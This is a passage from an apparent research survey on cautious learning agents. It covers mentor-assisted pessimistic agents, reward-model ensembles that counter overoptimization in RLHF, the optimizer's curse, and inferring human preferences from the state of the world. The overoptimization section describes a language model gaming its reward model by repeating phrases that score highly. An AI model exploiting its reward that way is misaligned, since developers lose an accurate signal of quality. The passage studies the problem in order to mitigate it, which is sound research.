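The plans in step 2 never include asking the mentor for help. The agent values each plan as if it would act alone forever, so removing the mentor doesn't change which plan it prefers, given the same beliefs. The robot with β = 0.95 goes round the tile, and without a mentor it will keep doing so as long as its beliefs stay the same. By the two checks, its caution comes from risk aversion. Without the mentor, the robot loses the chance to find out that the tile is ordinary and any assurance about how well it will perform.

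The mentor matters more when nothing is familiar to the agent. If every plan has a worst-case value of 0, the agent's definition lets it choose any of them, so without a mentor it could do anything, including something catastrophic. A newly installed agent with β close to 1 is likely to begin in this position, because almost any action might end all reward. Worst-case planning keeps the agent to familiar options only if it has some, and the mentor provides the first ones.

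This agent observes its rewards, so it avoids one difficulty of inverse reward design, where the worst-case choice depended on an arbitrary zero for each candidate reward function. Adding a constant to a world-model's rewards changes the rewards it predicts, so the agent's observations are evidence against the altered model. The agent has no observations of events that have never happened, and for those the designers' choice of 0 as the lowest possible reward determines how bad the worst case can be.

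### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent that can learn only by acting has no safe way to begin if mistakes are permanent. Suppose that one of two doors leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart. Every learner will choose wrongly in some version of this problem. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy proves that an agent can still learn well if an advisor sometimes acts for it and there are finitely many possible environments with finitely many states.

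*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states and uses no Bayesian posterior. Each state is a point in n-dimensional space, and the agent can measure how far it is from earlier states. The agent never observes a reward. It knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough, by standard measures, to be learnable. The mentor need not be optimal.

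The main assumption is local generalization. Copying what the mentor did in a nearby state changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most a constant L times the distance between the states.

At each step, the agent predicts the mentor's action from past answers. If it has seen the mentor take that action within a distance ε of the present state, it follows its prediction. Otherwise, it asks, copies the mentor and records the answer. It also asks at random now and then, to keep improving its predictions. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the regret grow at a rate of about

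T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret here is the reward that the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus what the agent earns. This is a stricter comparison than Cohen and Hutter's, which starts from the agent's present situation. An agent that had already gone through the wrong door would satisfy theirs, because from there the mentor could do no better.

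The result holds because the number of unnoticed wrong predictions grows slowly with T, while ε, which limits the harm of each, shrinks faster than that number grows. The total chance that a mistake takes the agent off the mentor's path therefore goes to 0. Keeping the average chance per step low would not be enough. If each of 10,000 steps carried a risk of only 0.001, the agent would get through them all with a probability of about 0.00005.

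This agent is cautious because it can ask a mentor. It doesn't average over a posterior on rewards or compute a worst case, and it would behave the same way under any reward function. Without a mentor, it could only follow untrained guesses. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't estimate how much an answer is worth. It follows a rule whose ε the designers fix in advance. They need such a rule because the theorem's guarantee is worst-case and must hold in every environment that meets the assumptions, however improbable.

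### What the guarantees cost

Cohen and Hutter prove that calls to the mentor become rare but don't give the rate at which this happens, and they know of no finite performance bounds for environments as general as theirs. Plaut and colleagues give a rate, but it becomes very slow as the number of dimensions grows.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
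|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures come from the formula with all constants set to 1, so only the trend matters. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and suggest starting with recorded data so that the agent asks fewer questions. Some supervision is unavoidable, however. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that without a learnable class of mentor policies, any algorithm either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

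Both approaches also require computations that nobody can yet do well. Assuming that the true model is among the candidates is harmless if the agent considers every computable world-model, but then nobody can calculate its posterior in practice. Planning also takes a lot of computation. With two actions, two observations, two possible rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure in Cohen and Hutter's appendix looks 44 steps ahead and goes through about 5 × 10³⁹ possible histories before each action. The procedure also takes a new minimum at every step, like the per-step planner for lava, so it can be more pessimistic than the agent they define. Plaut and colleagues avoid the posterior but need a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which they acknowledge is a major open problem.

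Finally, this agent misses good surprises, as the lava robot did. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to a sufficiently pessimistic agent. If nobody has ever cleared a blocked drain in a certain way, the agent will probably leave that method to the mentor, even if it is better. They still expect the agent to outperform a human mentor, because they think people "very often" miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain. This argument is informal, and they prove that an agent does better only in the coin example.

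A designer who is content with the mentor's level of skill can leave out reward. The agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model assigns probability 0.7 to crossing the tile and 0.3 to going round it, and another assigns 0.4 and 0.6, the agent crosses with probability 0.4, goes round with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.3.

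*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes this pessimistic imitator as a reference policy for an agent that maximizes reward, with a penalty for departing from that policy. The pessimistic imitator rules out anything the demonstrator might never do, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator would rule out only what the agent knows the demonstrator would never do. Sometimes no course of action stays close enough to such a reference, so the designer also has to let the agent refuse to act.

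## Averaging or penalizing disagreement among reward models in language-model training

The pessimistic agents of the previous section are mainly theoretical. Researchers who train language models have tested a simpler kind of pessimism, which lowers an answer's score when several learned reward functions disagree about it.

Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to score a language model's answers instead of writing a reward function by hand. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, often with PPO. They subtract from the score β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures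 how far the distribution over answers has moved. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. If developers train a language model too hard to maximize the reward model's scores, the scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that ended up repeating phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The reward model scored this text 7.1, while a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment scored it −0.9.

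Reward models can also disagree with each other. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten identical reward models on the same comparisons and found that they gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. A set of such models, called an ensemble, gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty about reward.

### Three ways to combine the scores

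Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ.

Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four give answer A a score of 1, but the fifth overrates it and gives it 11. All five give answer B a score of 2.

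| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −5 | 2 | B |

If the five models are a fair sample from the posterior, their mean estimates the posterior mean reward. By the argument in the first section, training on the mean is the same as training on a single reward model. The KL penalty does not change this, because it depends on the language model and not on the reward. The other two rules are not linear in reward, so they can make a language model avoid answers that the reward models score differently.

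They also depend on where each reward model has its zero, as the worst-case planner did in inverse reward design. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in score, so one model's scores could all be 10 points lower than the others' and fit the data equally well. The worst-case rule would then follow that one model and ignore the rest. Different zeros did not fully explain the disagreement among Banerjee and Gopalan's ten models, because the models also disagreed about the difference in score between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

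### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method described above.) They replace an uncertain reward r with the effective reward

r̃ = −β × log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the distribution of r. The formula describes a contest with an imaginary opponent, who may replace the distribution of r with a worse one but must pay β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach.

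For the shortcut in the first section, r is +2 with probability 0.9 and −13 with probability 0.1. At β = 10, the opponent's best move is to raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.33, which lowers the mean reward from 0.5 to −2.99. Adding the opponent's penalty of 2.00 gives an effective reward of −0.99.

| β | Effective reward of crossing | Mean minus variance/(2β) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
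| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 | Crosses |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.40 | Crosses |
| 10 | −0.99 | −0.51 | Goes round |
| 1 | −10.7 | −9.6 | Goes round |
| 0.1 | −12.8 | −100.8 | Goes round |

The robot has the same beliefs in every row, but it crosses only if β is above about 24. The formula approaches the mean as β grows, because the penalty keeps the opponent from changing anything, and it approaches the worst case of −13 as β nears 0 and the penalty disappears. If r has a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

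For other distributions, the third rule is an approximation. It is too optimistic at β = 10 because the shortcut's distribution has a long tail on the bad side. When β is below 0.75, it is too pessimistic and gives the crossing a value below −13, which is lower than any candidate reward function gives it. Answer A fell to −5 in the earlier example for the same reason.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the opponent as for the KL penalty in training, so that developers no longer have to choose λ. They acknowledge that the two values play different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues trained with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the suggested λ is 50, but used a λ of 0.1 in one of their main experiments. The paper by Hahami and colleagues is theoretical and does not test which value works better.

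The paper also derives an optimistic formula, β × log E[exp(r/β)]. It assumes that the probability that an answer is "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward, then averages that probability over the uncertainty. This gives good cases more weight than bad ones, so at β = 10 crossing is worth +1.19, more than the mean of 0.5. Maximizing expected reward with a KL penalty leads to neither formula, so a designer who uses one of them has added a preference for or against risk.

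A small ensemble may not include any model that treats the tile as harmful. Suppose each of five reward models independently has a 0.1 chance of doing so. With probability 0.59, none of them does, and the crossing is worth +2 under every rule. If even one does, the mean is −1 or lower, so the robot goes round under every rule. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference with five models. Hahami and colleagues make a related point about variance, which has a typical relative error of 71% when estimated from five models.

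### Coste and colleagues' comparison

The 2023 experiments used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which labeled the comparisons and judged the final answers, so that they could measure true quality exactly. In their main experiments, the ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same comparisons and differing only in their random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, they repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

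| | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, correct labels | True quality doesn't decline | Doesn't decline | Doesn't decline |
| Best-of-n, 25% wrong labels | Eventually declines | Doesn't decline | Doesn't decline |
| Best KL penalty for PPO, 25% wrong labels | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Growth of variance during PPO, 25% wrong labels | About 2.5 times | Not reported | About 20% |

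In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with wrong ones. Coste and colleagues report these figures for all three rules together, which suggests that much of the gain came from using five models and less came from penalizing disagreement.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and variance rules reduced but did not eliminate overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality significantly. Ensembles of four or five models did better than those of three, with little difference between four and five.

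The growth in variance helps explain why training against the mean did worse with wrong labels. It moved the language model toward answers that the reward models increasingly disagreed about, probably because some reward models overrated them. Subtracting the variance removed most of the incentive to write such answers.

### Moving less where scores are uncertain

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the score unchanged and weight the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score, so that the language model changes more slowly where the reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates the idea with three options. The first has the lowest true reward, but its estimate is so noisy that it may come out highest. A policy that chooses each option with equal probability starts with an average reward of 1.48. If it then follows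 the estimates and ignores their noise, it has a 39% chance of ending up worse than it started. Taking the variances into account reduces that chance to 0.15%.

A theorem generalizes this result. If the errors are independent and normal with known variances, the variance-aware policy is never more likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. The theorem doesn't cover how much either policy gains on average.

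The weighted penalty also directly discourages answers on which the reward models disagree. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and they have the same score, but the variance is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. With β = 1, the weighted objective is highest when the model gives the first answer 74% of the time, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would leave the split at 50%. The solution printed in both papers does not reproduce this result. It gives each answer a weight that depends on its score divided by its variance, so adding a constant to all the scores changes the policy it produces, even though the best policy under the objective stays the same. The experiments train on the objective itself, so the error does not affect them.

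In the 2024 experiment, caution reduced the average reward. The starting model, GPT-2, scored 0.19. Forty models trained in the ordinary way averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.06, while forty variance-aware models averaged only 0.22 with a variance of 0.012. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, about 39% of the variance-aware models were worse than the starting model, compared with about 27% of the ordinary ones, which is the opposite of what the theorem would suggest.

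The 2025 experiments were more favorable. With GPT-2, different prompts and eighty models of each kind, the variance-aware models averaged 0.34 and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference well within the noise. But only 5% of the variance-aware models ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. Variance-aware training also reduced this share in six tests with two larger language models, from 36% to 7% in one but only from 29% to 24% in two others. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions are statistically significant. With eighty models in each group, however, a standard test on the printed percentages gives p-values of about 0.19 for one reduction and 0.24 for two others, instead of the reported 0.03 to 0.04.

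The uncertainty in those six tests was also artificial. A large language model gave each text a range of plausible ratings, and training used a random number from that range as the reward. The "true" reward was the midpoint of the range. The errors were therefore random noise, and averaging several draws would have removed nearly all of it without an uncertainty penalty. The tests did not examine the different kind of error that arises when a reward model consistently overrates some kind of answer.

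### The optimizer's curse

Averaging the reward models' scores improved results in Coste and colleagues' experiments, even though it does not make a risk-neutral learner more cautious. It helped because the averaged scores are more accurate, and accuracy matters most when a learner picks the best of many options.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to pick overrated options, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the expected disappointment rises to about 2 with 30 options. With 12,500 options, the largest number of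 answers in Coste and colleagues' experiments, it would be about 3.9.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are 1 apart, Smith and Winkler give a disappointment of 0.54 in a 2007 correction to their paper, replacing the original figure of 0.22. In that case, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When the true values are 3 apart, the disappointment is 0.07.

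*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting in machine learning. A decision rule that does best on a sample of data performs better on that sample than it will in practice. Similarly, a language model that has learned to score highly on one reward model looks better by that score than it is.

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores each answer with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1.

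| How the answer is chosen | True value of the chosen answer, on average |
|---|---|
| Score of one reward model | 1.77 |
| Mean of five reward models with independent errors | 2.29 |
| Mean of five reward models that share half of their error variance | 1.98 |
| True value | 2.51 |

All four methods are risk-neutral. Averaging five models raises the true value of the chosen answer by 0.52 if their errors are independent, but by only 0.21 if half the error variance is common to all of them. In the second case, even an infinite ensemble would raise it only to 2.05. Variance within an ensemble doesn't reveal shared errors either. If all five models overrate long answers by the same amount, a penalty on disagreement doesn't correct the error. Yang and colleagues note earlier evidence that training can overoptimize all the members of an ensemble at once. Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models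 may be especially prone to this, because they share one network and differ only in its last layer.

### What a correct average already includes

In the example with 100 answers, the highest score from a single reward model averages 3.55, twice the chosen answer's average true value of 1.77. A learner that knows the distributions of the true values and the errors would halve each score to get its posterior mean, because half of the variance in scores is error. The posterior mean of the chosen answer then also averages 1.77, so the learner does not overestimate its choice on average, even though it picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers.

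Shrinking scores toward the prior mean can change which answer ranks highest if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar answer scores 1.5 and an unfamiliar one scores 3, with normal errors whose standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. If both true rewards have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior means are 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A learner that maximizes the raw score picks the unfamiliar answer, and one that maximizes the posterior mean picks the familiar answer, although neither learner is risk-averse.

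A variance penalty on the raw scores can lead to the same choice. With λ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the familiar answer's score to 1.5 − 0.125 = 1.375 and the unfamiliar one's to 3 − 2 = 1. It is therefore hard to tell from the experiments above whether a penalty works because it corrects overrated scores or because it makes the language model risk-averse. But the two effects differ for answers with low scores. If the familiar answer scores −1.5 and the unfamiliar one −3, the posterior means are −1.2 and −0.6, so the risk-neutral learner picks the unfamiliar answer. The penalty lowers the scores to −1.625 and −5, so a learner using it picks the familiar answer.

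The correction's accuracy depends on the prior. In the simulations of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a Bayesian estimate with the right prior stays accurate no matter how noisy the data are. If the true effects are much larger than the prior assumes, the estimate corrects too much, and uncorrected estimates improve relative to it. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction also depends on whether the goal is to estimate the value of a chosen option or to choose the option with the least regret.

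An ensemble of reward models is usually not a correct posterior. Its members start from different random seeds but learn from the same data, and nothing ensures that their average accounts for the noise in each score. If the average still overrates some answers, that would explain why optimizing it led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

Yang and colleagues compute an approximate posterior for a single reward model, which gives every answer a mean and a variance. The mean is, by construction, the reward model's original score. A learner that averaged over this posterior would therefore choose the same answers as one that ignored the uncertainty, so the benefits that Yang and colleagues report for best-of-n sampling came entirely from subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

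### From single answers to long plans

In all these experiments, the reward model scores a complete answer once, and nothing in the outside world changes while the language model writes. Coste and colleagues also trained their reward models in advance and never updated them, so the language model couldn't learn more about the reward by waiting. The experiments therefore can't test whether an agent keeps its options open or asks before acting. By the two checks in the first section, whatever caution the penalties produce is risk aversion.

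Disagreement could also guide learning. Coste and colleagues mention earlier work that used ensembles to choose which comparisons to request from people, and Hahami and colleagues mention a method that consults a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain. These methods resemble the robot that asks its owner about the tile, and a risk-neutral learner would have reason to use them. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help as much if developers keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons.

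The experiments provide evidence about an agent that plans over many steps to maximize a learned reward function. The optimizer's curse applies to such an agent too, because it searches many options for the highest score. Penalizing disagreement should help if the reward models make different mistakes, but the experiments do not show how to apply the penalty to a long plan.

Suppose ten tiles of the same unknown kind lie in the robot's path, and crossing them doesn't reveal what kind they are. At β = 100, the effective reward of one crossing is 0.39. If the robot adds up the effective rewards of all ten crossings, it gets +3.9 and crosses them all. But the ten crossings together are worth +20 with probability 0.9 and −130 with probability 0.1, and applying the formula to these totals gives −9.9, so the robot goes round. Adding up the effective rewards treats the tiles as independent risks,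 although they are either all harmful or all harmless. When a reward model scores a whole answer at once, developers don't have to choose between the two methods.

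## Reading preferences from the state of the world: beliefs that favor the status quo

The language models in the previous section avoided doubtful answers because developers penalized disagreement. A robot with no such penalty and no chance to learn more can still have a good reason to leave things alone. If someone has crossed a room every day for years and a vase in it is still unbroken, she has probably been careful not to break it.

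*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this observation into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path. The robot can predict that its path will break the vase, but the specified reward function doesn't penalize this. Because the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that Alice probably wants it to stay that way.

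### What an unbroken vase reveals

The robot sees only the present state of the world, s₀. It assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps, and that it knows how the world responds to actions. It also assumes that Alice, like the human in the off-switch game, errs mostly when little is at stake, because the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value to her. If w is a candidate set of weights on features such as the number of broken vases, the probability of the present state is

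P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(history | w),

where the sum runs over every history that ends in s₀. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that how much the state of the world reveals about Alice's preferences depends on the effort needed to keep it that way. A vase in a busy room stays intact only if Alice takes care not to break it, so few reward functions predict an intact vase. Dust settles on a vase whatever she wants, so a dusty vase is weak evidence of her preferences.

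Suppose that Alice's shortest route runs through the vase, and that going round it takes her 1 extra unit of effort. The robot considers three equally likely weights for a broken vase: −3, 0 and +3. If each trip is a separate choice, she goes round with probability 0.88 if the weight is −3, 0.27 if it is 0, and 0.02 if it is +3. After one trip that leaves the vase intact, the robot's mean weight is −2.2. Its own path through the vase would save it 2 units, which is less than the 2.2 it now expects to lose by breaking the vase.

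| What the robot knows | Mean weight on a broken vase | Value of the path through the vase | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the past | 0 | +2 | Breaks the vase |
| Alice has passed once | −2.2 | −0.2 | Goes round |
| Alice has passed five times | −3.0 | −1.0 | Goes round |
| Alice has passed five times, but the vase was 6 units out of her way | −0.2 | +1.8 | Breaks the vase |

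The prior is symmetric, so without evidence the mean weight is 0 and the robot ignores the vase, as a risk-neutral robot ignored lava with a mean weight of 0. Alice's history changes the mean. The robot in the second row would still go round the vase if it were certain that the weight was −2.2, or if it could never learn anything more. So by both checks, its caution comes from the mean reward, as it did when the chance of a harmful tile rose to 0.2.

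Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, searches for the single most probable set of weights instead of computing this mean. At each step, it works out how a change in the weights would affect the probability of each possible history, giving more importance to the histories that best explain s₀. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the posterior and taking the mean, which was slower and noisier. In both versions, the robot plans as if one set of weights were correct, so it has no uncertainty about them to hedge against.

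### Five small worlds

A robot that maximized only the inferred reward would usually do nothing, because the inference is very likely to give the present state the highest reward. Shah and colleagues therefore add λ times the written reward. They compare this method with two penalties for side effects, one on any change from the features of s₀ and one on making other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. They tuned the balance between the written reward and the other term for every method.

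| Environment | What the written reward leaves out | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Broken vases | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train running on a track | Broken trains and vases | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple trees and a basket | The whole task | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Battery-powered train, easy version | Nothing | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
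| Battery-powered train, hard version | Keeping the train running | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Broken vases | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A robot that follows only the written reward passes the easy battery test and fails the others. In the toy train test, the robot that avoids all change will immediately step on the train, because a broken train stays where it is.

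Reading preferences from the state can make a robot more active as well as more careful, as the apple and battery tests show. In the apple test, the robot finds two apples in a basket and, since "the apples didn't walk into the basket themselves", as Shah and Krasheninnikov put it, infers that Alice wants apples picked and starts picking. In the battery test, it sees that one of two batteries is gone and the train is still running, so it puts the other battery in the train. Both penalties discourage these actions. Shah and colleagues are unsure that this extra activity is desirable, since the robot might do the inferred task instead of the one that Alice set.

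RLSP fails with the far-away vase because Alice started in a known corner and had no reason to go near the vase, so she would have left it intact whatever she thought of it. When the robot instead considered every possible starting point, it avoided the vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door, and from there her shortest route would have broken it. In the ordinary vase room, the robot still avoided the vase after the same change, but the inference was weaker because many starting points gave Alice no chance to break anything.

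The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain what it sees. If it assumes too many, its conclusions about what to avoid get stronger, because the vase seems to have survived for longer, but its conclusions about what to do get weaker. For example, if it thinks Alice has collected only two apples in 100 steps, it will infer that she didn't want them much.

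These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose the features by hand and gave the robot a perfect model of each world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxes some of these requirements. Its algorithm learns the features and learns to simulate backwards from the observed state, but it still needs a simulator of the environment. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, it recovered fairly good performance on the original task from a small number of states and imitated some skills from a single state. Because these results are about copying behavior, they don't show that the method makes a robot careful in a complicated world.

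### An optimized world as a reason for pessimism

The robot can learn about the vase from Alice's history, but no robot can reconstruct the history of everything it might affect. A broader argument supports giving the robot a prior that favors the present state of the world. People have arranged the world to suit themselves, and evolution has fitted people to the world, so its present state is far better for them than most alternatives. Shah and Krasheninnikov conclude that most ways of changing it will be bad, and that doing nothing will often, though not always, be among the better options.

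If people tried 100 random arrangements of a room and kept the best one, a new random arrangement would have only a 1 in 101 chance of beating it. Another part of the argument is that if people could have recognized a better state in advance and reached it, they would probably be there already. A third part is that errors about unfamiliar states are lopsided. A large change may turn out somewhat better than expected, but it may also turn out catastrophic, up to human extinction, and that possibility lowers its average value.

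A rare catastrophe can dominate such an average. *Breaking the Optimizer's Curse* compares action A, which is worth 1 for certain, with action B, which has "an ~1% probability" of losing 1,000,000,000 and otherwise gains 10,000,002. The post gives the mean of B as 1.98 and warns that an agent that maximizes the mean would choose B. The mean is 1.98 only if the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 101, or about 0.99%. At exactly 1%, the mean is about −100,000, and the agent chooses A. At 0.98%, the mean is about +102,000.

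The post recommends comparing pessimistic estimates of each action instead, and looking for a safe way to learn more about B. Its example shows that averaging is fragile, because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe to two decimal places. But averaging still takes the catastrophe into account. If the probability is 2%, the mean of B is about −10 million, which is enough reason for the agent to avoid it.

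The argument depends on the beliefs being lopsided, because uncertainty alone would not make an agent cautious. If B also had a 1% chance of gaining 1,000,000,000, the two extremes would cancel and its mean would be about +9.8 million. An agent that thinks very good surprises are as likely as very bad ones has no reason to stay near what it knows.

The agent must also keep track of improbable disasters. A hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of a billion lowers expected reward by 100,000, so an agent that drops such hypotheses to save computation becomes less cautious. The agent can also be too cautious to act. If every unfamiliar act has a one in a million chance of losing a billion, the agent won't try a new coffee shop for a gain of 1, because the expected loss is 1,000. Such a prior is useful only if it assigns different risks to a new coffee shop and a new pathogen.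 Doing nothing also has risks, and if staying put has the same chance of disaster, the two expected losses cancel and the agent goes to the shop.

If people have not brought about a state, an agent may infer that the state is no better than the current one. This inference is weakest for a capable agent, because people have had no chance to reject a state that only the agent can bring about. The agent's only reason to think such a state is bad is the general belief that most states are bad.

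Even if the argument is right about what an agent should believe, it does not provide a way to build an agent with those beliefs. Developers do not write a neural network's beliefs by hand, and a designer who could specify the right prior would still have to make the network plan with it.

### Histories that mislead

The inference about the vase is only as accurate as the robot's account of the past. If the robot doesn't know that dust settles on vases by itself, it will conclude that Alice wants her vase dusty. If it arrives the day before she moves house, it may conclude that she likes living among cardboard boxes, because the algorithm treats the present state as the end of her plan. The model also includes only one person, whereas billions of people with different preferences shaped the real world.

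Some of the inferred preferences are accidental. When the robot knew where Alice had started, it inferred that she slightly liked carpets, because her likely routes crossed them. This inferred preference largely disappeared when the robot considered other starting points.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats the present state as an option that people picked from all possible states. The probability of each state grows exponentially with the unweighted average reward of the histories that end in it. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people prefer to keep off it. But the formula also covers things that nobody controls. Suppose the sky is gray, and the robot thinks gray skies are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to Alice, with clear skies worth 0. With a rationality parameter of 1, and considering only today's sky, the robot becomes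 73% sure that she likes gray skies. A robot using RLSP would learn nothing from the sky, because it would be gray under either reward function. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer may get the implied set of options wrong, and limiting it to states that Alice could have brought about would fix this case.

RLSP has the opposite weakness, since it learns nothing about good things that people did not produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. A risk-neutral robot with a symmetric prior would then give oxygen no weight. The broader argument does cover oxygen, because evolution fitted people to the air they breathe, but only through the prior.

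A robot that favors the present state can also resist changes that people want. If Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to clean it, the inferred reward won't favor cleanliness. When the two reward functions are added, the size of λ determines which one prevails. In the vase example, where one trip gave a mean weight of −2.2, the robot breaks the vase once λ is above about 1.1. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's own task from the things she wants left unchanged, or asking her about the conflict.

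The mess shows at most that tidying was not worth Alice's effort. A robot that can tidy with almost no effort should still do it if its model of Alice includes what her effort was worth to her.

### How much of the caution comes from the prior

The same limit applies to the vase. If Alice never made mistakes, her detours would show only that she loses more than 1 unit if the vase breaks. The robot's detour takes 2 units, so whether it should go round would depend on its prior over weights below −1. The evidence in the table seemed stronger because the model assumes that Alice sometimes errs. She would go round 62% of the time if the weight were −1.5 and 88% of the time if it were −3, so five safe trips favor −3. The robot's confidence that she cares that much therefore comes from an assumption about how often she errs.

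The range of candidate weights also matters. If the robot considers only weights of −1, 0 and +1, five safe trips bring the mean to about −0.96, and the path through the vase is still worth +1.0. Further trips will not change the robot's choice, because the mean cannot fall below −1.

In the experiments, the prior on each weight was a normal distribution. A wider prior lets the inferred weights grow larger, which has the same effect as lowering λ. Shah and colleagues also tried centering the prior on the written reward instead of on zero. They point out that this describes Alice poorly. She writes a reward function because she wants something to change, so the written reward will differ predictably from the preferences that shaped the room. This method performed very similarly to adding the inferred and written rewards, with some evidence that adding them was slightly more robust. For a vase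 in a busy room, then, the evidence determines the direction of the robot's caution and the prior strongly affects its strength, but for a state that nobody has ever been able to reach, the prior determines both.
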